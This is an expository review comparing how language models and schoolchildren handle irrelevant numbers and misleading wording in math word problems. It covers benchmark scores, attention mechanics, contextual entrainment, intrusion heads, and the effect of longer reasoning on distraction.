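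Five OpenAI models answered every problem five times, which gave 7,175 answers in all. The researchers told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. One researcher then read and coded every answer, and a second coded 8% of them independently, with good agreement. Apart from answers that were simply wrong, they used four categories:

- "Solved" means that the model calculated an answer from the given information. For example, o3 worked out Lewis's savings over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks without comment.
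- "Noticed" means that it remarked on something odd but calculated anyway. GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, called this unusual and carried on.
- "Addressed" means that it adapted the problem or made a realistic assumption. Asked about sales of Christmas cards after December, o3 expected them to fall to about zero.
- "Declined" means that it said the problem had no meaningful answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with the captain's age.

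Which of these was acceptable depended on the problem. The model had to solve a standard problem and address one that needs real-world knowledge, such as the one about sawing planks. If the story was strange but the question had an answer, as in a problem about Scottish unicorns, any response except a wrong answer was acceptable. If the problem made no sense, the model had to address the fault or decline, so noticing it was not enough. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

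| Model | Classical problematic problems | Mathematics education | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 92.4 |

o3 solved all 213 standard problems from across the sources in all five runs. The newer models' scores on SVAMP stayed slightly lower, partly because 9 of the 100 problems drawn from it made no sense.

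The classical problems were much harder. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 80%, but GPT-5 gave only one more acceptable answer than o3 out of 195. One problem asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope a man must tie together to stretch between poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives 8, which leaves no rope for the knots. GPT-5 was the only model to get this right, and it did so only once.

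All five models declined to answer about a third of the problems that made no sense, mostly ones like the captain problem, where the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers. Newer models were better at repairing subtler faults, but o3 still calculated an answer to 29% of these problems without comment.

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51% is well above the 17% of realistic answers that Flemish fifth-graders gave in 1994. The two sets of problems only partly overlap, though, and the classical ones may have been in the models' training data. Strohmaier and colleagues wrote new versions of the PISA problems to guard against this, but they used the classical problems as published, so a model may decline to guess the captain's age because its training data covered that problem.

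Their results also provide little evidence of how models handle surplus numbers, because none of their problem types is a realistic, solvable problem with one unneeded number, like the crayon problem. A model could fail to account for the knots in the rope problem and still correctly leave out the pens.

### Which tests still separate models?

Standard word problems no longer distinguish between strong models. The classical problems still left room for improvement in 2025, but they did not distinguish o3 from GPT-5. Researchers do not seem to have published GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

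Apple never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026) made their own version in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three remarks for each template, and the researchers chose one that was tempting but didn't change the answer. They also wrote a neutral clause that used the same number harmlessly, and another with no digits. These two clauses provide the comparison that GSM-IC lacked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

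| Model | Original problem | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause, same number | Tempting remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 55.6 |

Extra text alone barely lowered scores. An unneeded number in a neutral clause lowered the first two models' scores by 5 to 8 points, and the tempting remark lowered them by 17 and 30. A third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, lost only 2 points with the neutral number but 16 with the remark.

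Llama 3.3 gave about 1,100 wrong answers to the 5,000 problems with remarks. In at least 720 of these, or about two-thirds, its written reasoning included the number from the remark. By comparison, 83% of wrong answers to the crayon problem came from adding all the numbers.

The size of the drop depends heavily on who writes the remarks and how they run the test. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 57 points in Apple's version, from 79.1% to 22.3%, but by only 30 in Qu and Gomes's. Apple also gave the models eight solved examples, whereas Qu and Gomes gave none. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a new model's score on one version with an old model's score on the other.

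Within a single test, stronger models generally keep more of their accuracy, as o1-preview did on GSM-NoOp and Llama 3.3 did here. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) similarly reports that, in the older Llama 2 family, only the smallest model clearly got worse when complex problems included irrelevant numbers. The best current models probably lose less than any of these, but this is a guess from the trend. The kiwi problem is now so well known that a correct answer would prove little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) uses harder material, including olympiad-level problems, to test whether models reason worse when a problem is surrounded by unrelated text.

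### What tempts models and learners?

The next table compares the features that make a distractor tempting. The GSM-IC figures are percentages correct with the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Feature of the distractor | Models | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the topic | 63.1 when it fits, 80.7 when it doesn't | Similar information is harder to spot |
| Involves someone linked to the story | 68.3 if linked, 76.6 if a stranger | Not tested separately |
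| Contains a number | A neutral clause does harm only if it has a number | Extra numbers do harm, extra words don't |
| Has a number of similar size | 70.2 if similar, 74.6 if not | Not tested separately |
| Suggests a calculation | Much more harmful than a neutral clause with the same number | Misleading keywords cause errors, but in problems without surplus numbers |

Pupils and models are both more easily distracted by information that resembles what they need, and this is the best-supported similarity between them. For example, pupils add the number of pens to the number of crayons, and models subtract the small kiwis from the total number of kiwis. Both more easily ignore facts from another story, such as a stranger's shoe size or the lemonade that Shelley sells while Anthony is out running. Even so, off-topic sentences lowered the model's accuracy in GSM-IC from 95.0% to 80.7% with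 the chain-of-thought prompt.

Models and learners also both respond to words that usually go with a particular operation. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models often multiplied when a problem contained the word "discount", regardless of context, much as some pupils add when they see "more". The school studies of keywords didn't include surplus numbers, though, so the similarity is loose.

The effect of number size is harder to compare between people and models. In GSM-IC, an irrelevant number similar in size to the relevant ones made the problem only slightly harder, and almost no harder with the least-to-most prompt (77.2% against 77.8%). Adults more often added the prices of things Joey didn't buy when all the prices were awkward, but those studies varied the difficulty of the whole sum, not the size of the irrelevant numbers relative to the rest.

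People also seem to be tempted to use an irrelevant number when ignoring it would leave them with nothing to calculate, as in the problem about the shepherd who buys goats. The GSM-IC problems can't show whether models share this weakness, because all of the problems take at least two steps to solve. GSM-NoOp also starts from multi-step problems.

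## Do the explanations for learners also hold for models?

A model and a pupil who both add the pens to the crayons may do so for different reasons. The three explanations for pupils' errors (learned expectations, direct translation and trouble suppressing information) each have a possible counterpart in models. Models are also easier to experiment on than children, because researchers can delete the question from a thousand problems, change a model's training data, or switch off part of the model while it runs.

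### What problem collections teach

Models have no teacher to please, but they learn from examples, so they could pick up the same expectations as pupils from the same kinds of problems. To review which problems researchers give to models, Strohmaier and colleagues screened 1,061 papers from before 2025 and kept 213 that tested language models on word problems. These studies used 84 collections of problems, but 146 studies used GSM8K and 64 used SVAMP, which both consist mainly of standard problems. Only seven studies used GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to problems, and three used classic problems from research on how people learn mathematics.

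Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models may therefore have become optimised for standard problems. They think marking makes this worse, because most studies use a program to compare the model's answer with a stored solution. This rewards finding a number, and very few problems give credit for questioning the problem or declining to answer.

The review doesn't fully establish this. It counts the collections that researchers used for testing, which may differ from what developers used for training. A standard problem can also contain an irrelevant number. SVAMP's writers deliberately added irrelevant information to 281 of its 1,000 problems. One problem mentions that Dorothy had 50 pencils, when the question is how many Jack has left after giving her some of his. Training on standard problems could therefore teach a model that every problem has a numerical answer without teaching it that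 every number matters.

SVAMP comes from *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel and colleagues, 2021). The researchers suspected that programs were using shortcuts to solve older collections of word problems. They tested three systems that turn a word problem into an equation. These systems were far smaller than today's chatbots and learned from a few thousand problems at most. The researchers trained them on complete problems, then deleted the question from every test problem. The table shows the best system's percentage of correct answers and the score a program would get by always choosing the most common form of equation.

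| Collection | With the question | Without the question | Most common equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7 | 77.7 | 17.7 |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2 | 64.4 | 21.2 |
| SVAMP | 43.8 | 30.8 | 11.7 |

On the two older collections, the system could usually solve a problem without the question. If a story about someone who has 8 pens and gives away 3 nearly always ends by asking how many are left, a system can subtract without reading that far. Patel and colleagues also built a system that had no information about word order, and it still solved 77.9% of MAWPS. It often relied on a single word, such as "every". When John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, it correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and the question was how many houses he visited, it multiplied 3 by 24 instead of dividing 24 by 3.

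This habit matters because the question determines which numbers are irrelevant. The 3 pens are irrelevant only because the problem asks about crayons. A system that has learned to do without the question can't tell which numbers to leave out. On SVAMP, the best system solved 78.3% of problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three. Some of the three-number problems needed all three numbers, but the system's accuracy also works out lower on problems with irrelevant information (about 26%) than on the rest (about 51%).

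Patel and colleagues then added part of SVAMP to the training problems, much like changing a class's textbooks, and tested the systems on the rest. The best accuracy rose from 43.8% to about 65%. This supports learned expectation as an explanation for these systems, but the new problems varied in many ways, so some of the gain may have come from changes other than the irrelevant information.

Current models have learned from far more text, and the newer ones in Strohmaier's test did well on SVAMP. The 2021 results therefore show how a program can acquire a pupil's expectations, but they don't show that today's models have them. Some evidence also suggests that expectation isn't the main cause in larger models. Telling the GPT-3 model in the GSM-IC study that it could ignore irrelevant information helped only a little, and it should have helped more if the model's only problem was a mistaken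 belief about the rules.

### Misleading keywords

Solvers who use direct translation tend to make errors when a keyword suggests the wrong operation. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, looked for such errors in models. They divided problem solving into understanding the text, planning the solution and doing the arithmetic, and tested one difficulty known from children at each step:

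- **Misleading keywords:** Alice has 5 apples, and the solver has to find how many Bob has. Children find this easier if the problem says that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice than if it says that Alice has 3 more than Bob.
- **Comparisons:** Children find 5 − 3 easier when Alice gives 3 apples away than when the problem compares her apples with Bob's.
- **Carrying:** Children find arithmetic harder when they have to carry or borrow a digit, as in 22 − 3.

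The researchers used a program to generate new problems, so the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each test had 500 pairs of problems that differed, as far as possible, only in the feature being tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Helpful / misleading keyword | Transfer / comparison | No carrying / carrying |
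|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 82.8 / 61.4 | 99.0 / 76.2 | 97.0 / 95.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2 / 87.8 | 97.0 / 93.0 | 97.8 / 98.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4 / 72.4 | 99.2 / 91.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 |

The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and prompt. Misleading keywords significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of them, and comparisons did so in 21. Carrying made a significant difference in only one.

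Direct translation seems to explain the keyword results only in part. A solver that always followed the keyword would get nearly every misleading problem wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo got 72% of them right, so the models seem to lean towards the keyword without depending on it. As in the keyword studies with pupils, none of the problems was designed to contain a surplus number, so the test shows only that models have a tendency that could lead them to use one.

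Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible cause is the training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they examined three public collections of problems that the models had probably been trained on. These contained 260 problems about giving and receiving and 18 comparison problems, of which 15 had helpful wording and 3 had misleading wording. If this explanation is right, models learned direct translation, and they use keywords for much the same reason as pupils whose textbooks contain mostly reliable ones.

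These models are now old. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of human bias. Those tests did not cover keywords in word problems, but the result is a reason not to assume that current models still have GPT-4 Turbo's weaknesses.

### Do models form a situation model?

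Strohmaier and colleagues go further, claiming that language models always translate directly and never form a situation model. They argue from how language models generate text, which is by repeatedly picking a probable next token. Given "three plus two is", they write, a language model produces "five" because it has learned that this word usually comes next, not because it calculates. Step-by-step reasoning and tools such as calculators make the process look more human, but in their view the language model still has no picture of the situation.

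They add that models have no experience of the world. A person learns that a balloon can't be cleanly divided by watching one pop, while a model has to infer this from how often words occur together. They also point to their test results, in which models did almost perfectly on standard problems and worse on problematic ones, as a very good direct translator would.

The weak point of the argument is that it infers how a model works out its answer from how it delivers it. A pupil also writes one word at a time, and nobody takes this as proof that the pupil pictured nothing. Picking a probable token is the last stage of a long calculation, and it doesn't tell us what the earlier stages represent. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

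*Physics of Language Models* (2024) does this with probes, which are simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a model's internal states. The model had learned from many grade-school problems. Before it wrote any of its solution, the probes could identify which quantities the solution would need. In the crayon problem, they would identify the two numbers of crayons as needed and the number of pens as not needed. Except on some very hard, unfamiliar problems, the probes did much better than guessing and much better than probes of a model with random settings.

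The probes also showed that, before reaching the question, the model had computed which quantities depended on which others, including quantities it didn't need for the answer. The paper contrasts this with people, who usually work backwards from the question and often overlook the quantities they don't need.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that models go straight from numbers to a calculation. But a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and a model trained on such problems may not be typical. Knowing which quantities depend on which others is also closer to a mathematical model than a situation model. A program could represent those dependencies perfectly and still ignore the fact that half-metre offcuts of plank can't be combined into longer planks.

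The ability to picture planks matters less in problems with surplus numbers. To leave out the pens, a solver only needs to represent that the number of crayons doesn't depend on them. Models could therefore have everything they need to solve the crayon problem, even if Strohmaier and colleagues are right that models lack a realistic picture of the world.

Their results also don't fit well with their claim that models consider the real situation only when they can't solve the problem otherwise. The plank problem has an easy, unrealistic answer, yet o3 took the real situation into account in 85% of its answers to problems of that kind, up from 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, most of these problems were published classics, so the models may have learned the answers from their training data.

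Wrong answers to absurd problems also don't prove, on their own, that a solver has no picture of the situation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, notes that people make systematic errors too, and compares some failures of models with the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a false assumption in a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They understand the story but don't check the question against it. A model that calculates an answer to a senseless problem may likewise represent the situation but fail to check the question against it.

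### Attention and clutter

The idea that learners have trouble suppressing information has a more literal counterpart in models. A language model contains many attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights. To get a token's weight, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of that token's score and divides the result by the total for all the tokens:

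weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

An attention head's output is a weighted average of the information from all the tokens. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so even an irrelevant token gets at least a tiny weight, which leaves less for the others.

If one needed token scores 5 points higher than each of n other tokens, its weight is e^5 ÷ (e^5 + n), where e^5 is about 148.

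| Number of other tokens | Weight of the needed token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

The needed token leads each of the other tokens by as many points in the last row as in the first, but the last row has many more other tokens. To keep a weight of 60% among 1,000 other tokens, it would need a lead of about 7.3 points instead of 5. Each further tenfold increase in the number of other tokens would require another 2.3 points.

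A real model is more complicated. The other tokens don't all get the same score, and a single distractor that scores as high as the needed token can draw away as much attention weight as 148 ordinary ones. A model also has many heads, which can attend to different things. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. Even when a head gives a token a high weight, the information it takes from that token may have little effect on the answer. Each head also adds its output to what the model has already computed, so a head whose attention is badly diluted doesn't erase the other heads' output.

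The example helps explain why very long texts could cause trouble, but it explains little about errors on ordinary word problems. The crayon problem has only a few dozen tokens, and one more sentence wouldn't dilute attention much. In the test by Qu and Gomes, a neutral clause without digits barely lowered accuracy. If dilution were the main cause of errors, that clause should have lowered it more.

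Models don't seem to share people's memory limits either. Carrying a digit is hard for people partly because it takes up working memory, and Opedal and colleagues found almost no sign of this difficulty in models. The whole problem stays in a model's context while it works, so the model doesn't have to remember the relevant facts as the Italian children did. If models have trouble suppressing information, limited memory probably isn't the reason.

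### The pull of words already in the context

*Llama See, Llama Do* describes a more specific way irrelevant text can affect a model, which it calls contextual entrainment. When a word appears in the context, the model becomes more likely to produce it later, even if it has nothing to do with the question. For example, after reading "Japan is in Asia", Llama 3.1 8B gave a higher probability to "Asia" as Greece's continent. Reading just the word "Asia" had a similar effect. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes.

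All five models tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, showed this effect. The distracting words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could make them 10 to 100 times as likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the meaning of the text matters as well as the presence of a word.

They then used an automatic search to look for the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B. The aim was to find a small set of heads that, when switched off, would make the model favour the correct word over the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table gives the distracting word's average rank among all possible next words, ordered by the probability the model gave them.

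| Model | No distracting sentence | Distracting sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 1,757th | 38th |
| 36 heads off | 1,707th | 1,290th |

Switching off these heads removed most of the effect and lowered scores on other tasks, such as spelling correction and translation, by at most about 3%. This is stronger evidence of a cause than exists for memory or inhibition in pupils, because the model researchers changed part of the mechanism and the effect shrank. But entrainment only made the wrong word more likely, and the correct capital still ranked first throughout, so the experiment does not show how often entrainment causes errors.

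The search found a different set of heads for each kind of question, so the researchers concluded that the heads were task-specific. Later work found more overlap. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched the same model for heads across 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals or parts and wholes. They measured how much the distracting sentence reduced the model's preference for the correct word, and how much of that preference returned when they switched off 80 heads. On average, a set chosen from a mixture of relations worked about as well as sets chosen for each relation separately, and both restored more of the preference than the distracting sentence had removed. The separate sets still worked best on the relations they were chosen for.

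*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the idea from words to whole sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. A sentence in the context became a more likely response even when it was false. This effect shrank as models grew, in families that ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). But in larger models, the context had a greater effect on responses that did not appear in it. Larger models may therefore be less likely to copy a distractor but still change their answer because of it. As in the earlier studies, switching off 2% to 4% of the heads reduced entrainment without harming performance.

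Researchers know much less about models that process images as well as text. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,500 test items for such models but deliberately reports no results. One item pairs a picture of birds flying above the Taj Mahal with a question about which flying creatures are in it. Some of the distracting text mentions kites and drones, which fit the scene but aren't animals, and some mentions cats and fish, which are animals but don't fit the scene. Results on items like this could help show which kind of similarity makes a distractor hard to ignore, which is also unclear for pens and crayons.

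None of this implies that models and people are distracted by the same process. *Llama See, Llama Do* says that its term describes patterns in what models produce and makes no claim about human thinking.

### Intrusion heads

Entrainment makes a wrong word more likely, but irrelevant text can also lower a model's score for the right word. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this second effect in *The Intrusion Pathway*. A model completing "The capital of Germany is" gives "Berlin" a high score, which it converts into a probability. Adding "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered that score by 1.1, although the sentence doesn't suggest another city. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, probably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

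The researchers traced this effect in five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They looked for what they called intrusion heads, which are attention heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer than they had without it. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads were among the heads the researchers had identified as causing entrainment, so the two effects seem to involve at least partly different components.

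The model still contained information about Germany after it read the irrelevant sentence about computers, but the intrusion heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that sentence. Most of the drop in support for "Berlin" came from these heads passing on less information from the question. They also passed on more about computers, but this did not directly count against "Berlin". This fits how attention works, since weight given to one token is not available to others, although here the effect is in particular heads and not the model as a whole.

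Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model produces its answer. They chose these heads using simple factual questions and left out heads that help the model find useful information. They blocked the same heads when testing four models on tasks with added distractors. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors this recovered.

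| Task | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| GSM-DC (word problems with several distractors) | 57.3% |
| GSM-IC (word problems with one irrelevant sentence) | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions with unneeded encyclopedia paragraphs) | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions with unneeded abstracts) | 63.3% |
| Average | 56.9% |

Blocking the 20 highest-scoring heads, including some that also read useful information, recovered only 30.5% on average. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without distractors. This recovered 97.6%, which suggests nearly all the harm passes through that position. This method isn't a practical solution, because anyone with the clean text could give it to the model directly.

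These results are the best evidence so far that models have something like trouble suppressing irrelevant information when they solve word problems. Blocking a few attention heads' access to the context improved accuracy on problems with unneeded numbers, even though the researchers chose those heads using sentences about unrelated topics. But the models were small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the same heads matter in the strongest models.

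The intervention also leaves the hardest part of the task, deciding what is relevant, to the researchers. They have to specify which parts of the text the heads may not attend to. This is more like covering part of the page for a pupil than teaching the pupil to tell pens from crayons.

Suppression also can't easily explain why some distractors do more harm than others. A neutral clause and a tempting remark can put the same number into the context, so entrainment should make that number more likely in both cases. But in the test by Qu and Gomes, the tempting remark lowered accuracy three to eight times as much as the neutral clause. Differences in meaning may strengthen entrainment somewhat, as they do with false statements, but most of the harm seems to come from how the remark suggests using the number. Learned expectations and direct translation explain that harm better.

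## Does longer reasoning help a model ignore what is irrelevant?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Developers typically train such models on problems with known answers and reinforce the traces that led to correct answers. The resulting traces often include planning, backtracking and double-checking.

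Longer reasoning should help a model ignore distractors. A model that has added the pens to the crayons can reread the question, which asks only about crayons, and correct the total before answering. But a longer trace also gives the model more chances to include the pens in its calculation.

### Counting two pieces of fruit

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested models on questions that need almost no reasoning. They told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant statements, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. In 2,500 questions the distractors contained numbers, such as probabilities, and in another 2,500 they were snippets of code.

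The researchers compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural setup, they gave no such instruction, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter traces with the longer ones.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces got longer, in both the natural and controlled setups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because its traces were shorter. With code as the distractor, longer reasoning in the controlled setup lowered Claude's accuracy to about 80% but improved o3's accuracy.

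The natural setup can't show that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused. This could explain DeepSeek's decline. Claude's decline in the controlled setup is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused errors.

The reasoning traces suggest how models get distracted. Models started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. They tried to use everything in the prompt, much like pupils who believe that every number in a problem matters.

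Familiar wording caused a different error. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and applied its complicated solution instead of answering "1". In the controlled setup, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, especially for o3, apparently because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. Experienced pupils make a similar mistake when they recognise a type of problem and subtract two distances without considering the directions.

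Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, a test that adds an irrelevant sentence to school math problems. This may be because those problems require a calculation even without the added sentence, whereas the fruit question requires none once the model ignores the extra material.

### Clutter in eleven kinds of test

*Lost in the Noise* covers a much wider range of tasks, using 11 existing tests of answering questions from documents, reasoning, social bias and related behaviour, and tool use. It ran each test with no distractor and with each of three kinds of added text: random documents, unrelated chat history, and "lookalike text" (the table's term), which resembled the question but didn't help answer it. After checks to remove distractors that changed or gave away an answer, each condition had 2,766 examples. The table shows average scores for the seven models.

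| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Lookalike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

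The paper's headline loss of "up to 80%" comes from the last row. It is misleading because the averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down, and the model in that row scored 0.8 on one set of customer-service tasks. Its arithmetic mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 29%.

Losses also varied greatly between tasks. With lookalike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 93.0 to 33.7 on a test of social bias, although nothing in the added text was meant to provoke bias. Giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator improved their results on tasks without distracting material but worsened them on tasks with it. The paper suggests that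 the models relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

The researchers grouped the examples by how similar the distractor was to the question. The more similar it was, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to having more to read. The researchers call this inverse scaling, meaning that more reasoning leads to worse results. But similarity could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this is weaker evidence than Claude's decline in the controlled setup.

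The proposed remedy changes the training reward. A reward based only on correct answers is the same whether a model was misled or didn't know the answer. The researchers therefore had models mark the information they were relying on, and gave an extra reward when it matched the useful part of the text. They call this a rationale-aware reward. The next table compares it with other remedies on three models given lookalike text.

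| Remedy | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Better instructions | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Training on worked answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for answers and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The full remedy did best every time, but the extra reward added only about 2 points. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers on cluttered problems.

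### Irrelevant text can lengthen or shorten reasoning

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added short, unrelated sentences to 225 mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of three sentences led to a wrong answer. On its own, one of the three sentences had no effect, while the most harmful doubled the error rate. The sentences also made some answers much longer, including some that were still correct. The researchers had searched for sentences that would mislead models, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm an ordinary irrelevant sentence would do.

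Long passages of irrelevant text seem to shorten reasoning instead. In one condition of *Reasoning Shift*, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before an olympiad-level problem. The reasoning traces of gpt-oss-120b shrank from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept most of its reasoning and lost only 2.5 points of accuracy.

The models mainly cut back on checking. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3 32B reached its first possible answer after about 12% fewer tokens, but its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%. The researchers then deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning traces and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the same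 problem and trace. It also wrote "wait" half as often with the irrelevant text.

The number of tokens a model uses is a poor guide to whether reasoning helps. Irrelevant text that looks relevant can lead a model to discuss it at length, while plainly unrelated text can make it stop before checking its answer. The Shakespeare text did little harm on easy problems, where a first answer is more likely to be right.

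### Have newer models overcome this?

Some newer models resist distractors better. On the logic puzzles in *QMFOL* (2026), GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most other models when a puzzle included 20 distractors. A check on Qwen3 32B, the least robust model, showed that the distractors caused most of the accuracy loss, not the added length. *QMFOL* suggests that distractors can also prompt deeper reasoning, because some answers changed from wrong to right.

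Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will ignore irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Most of the open models it tested handled 32 of these rules. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus got everything right with 128, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model fell to 65% with 64, and some models without reasoning training did better.

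Steady averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by less than one point on each test. But its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by between 4 and 12 points, after a correction for chance, and gains on other questions offset these losses. Different models failed on different questions, so it is hard to predict from the questions alone which answers will change.

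Most of those results come from models using little or no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on one of the tests and found that answers were somewhat more stable when models reasoned more. This is evidence that longer reasoning helps, at least when the irrelevant text is meaningless. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

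A model that uses a distractor may have failed to recognise that it was irrelevant, or may have recognised this and used it anyway. Researchers have studied this distinction most closely in cases where information is missing.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 school problems. In one original problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. If any one of those numbers is missing, nobody can work out his weekly distance. The researchers also made 300 problems that resemble the captain problem by pairing the story from one problem with the question from another, such as a story about cookies that ends by asking how many pencils someone has.

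| Model | Declined, number missing | Declined, question mismatched | Average length, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 46.9% | 96.3% | 202 tokens |
| o1 | 55.7% | 99.0% | 838 tokens |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 93.0% | 1,516 tokens |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 84.3% | 3,246 tokens |

Long reasoning clearly didn't ensure that a model would decline, but o1 did better than GPT-4o, so it didn't always prevent it either.

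In 95.5% of its traces on the problems with missing numbers, DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, on average by about the second step. So on at least 79% of these problems, it expressed doubt but still didn't decline to answer. These figures may overstate its doubt, because a single doubtful step was enough to count and the traces averaged 54 steps. But the doubt was more than a habit of style, because words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" appeared about 45 times per trace on these problems and about 4 times on complete ones.

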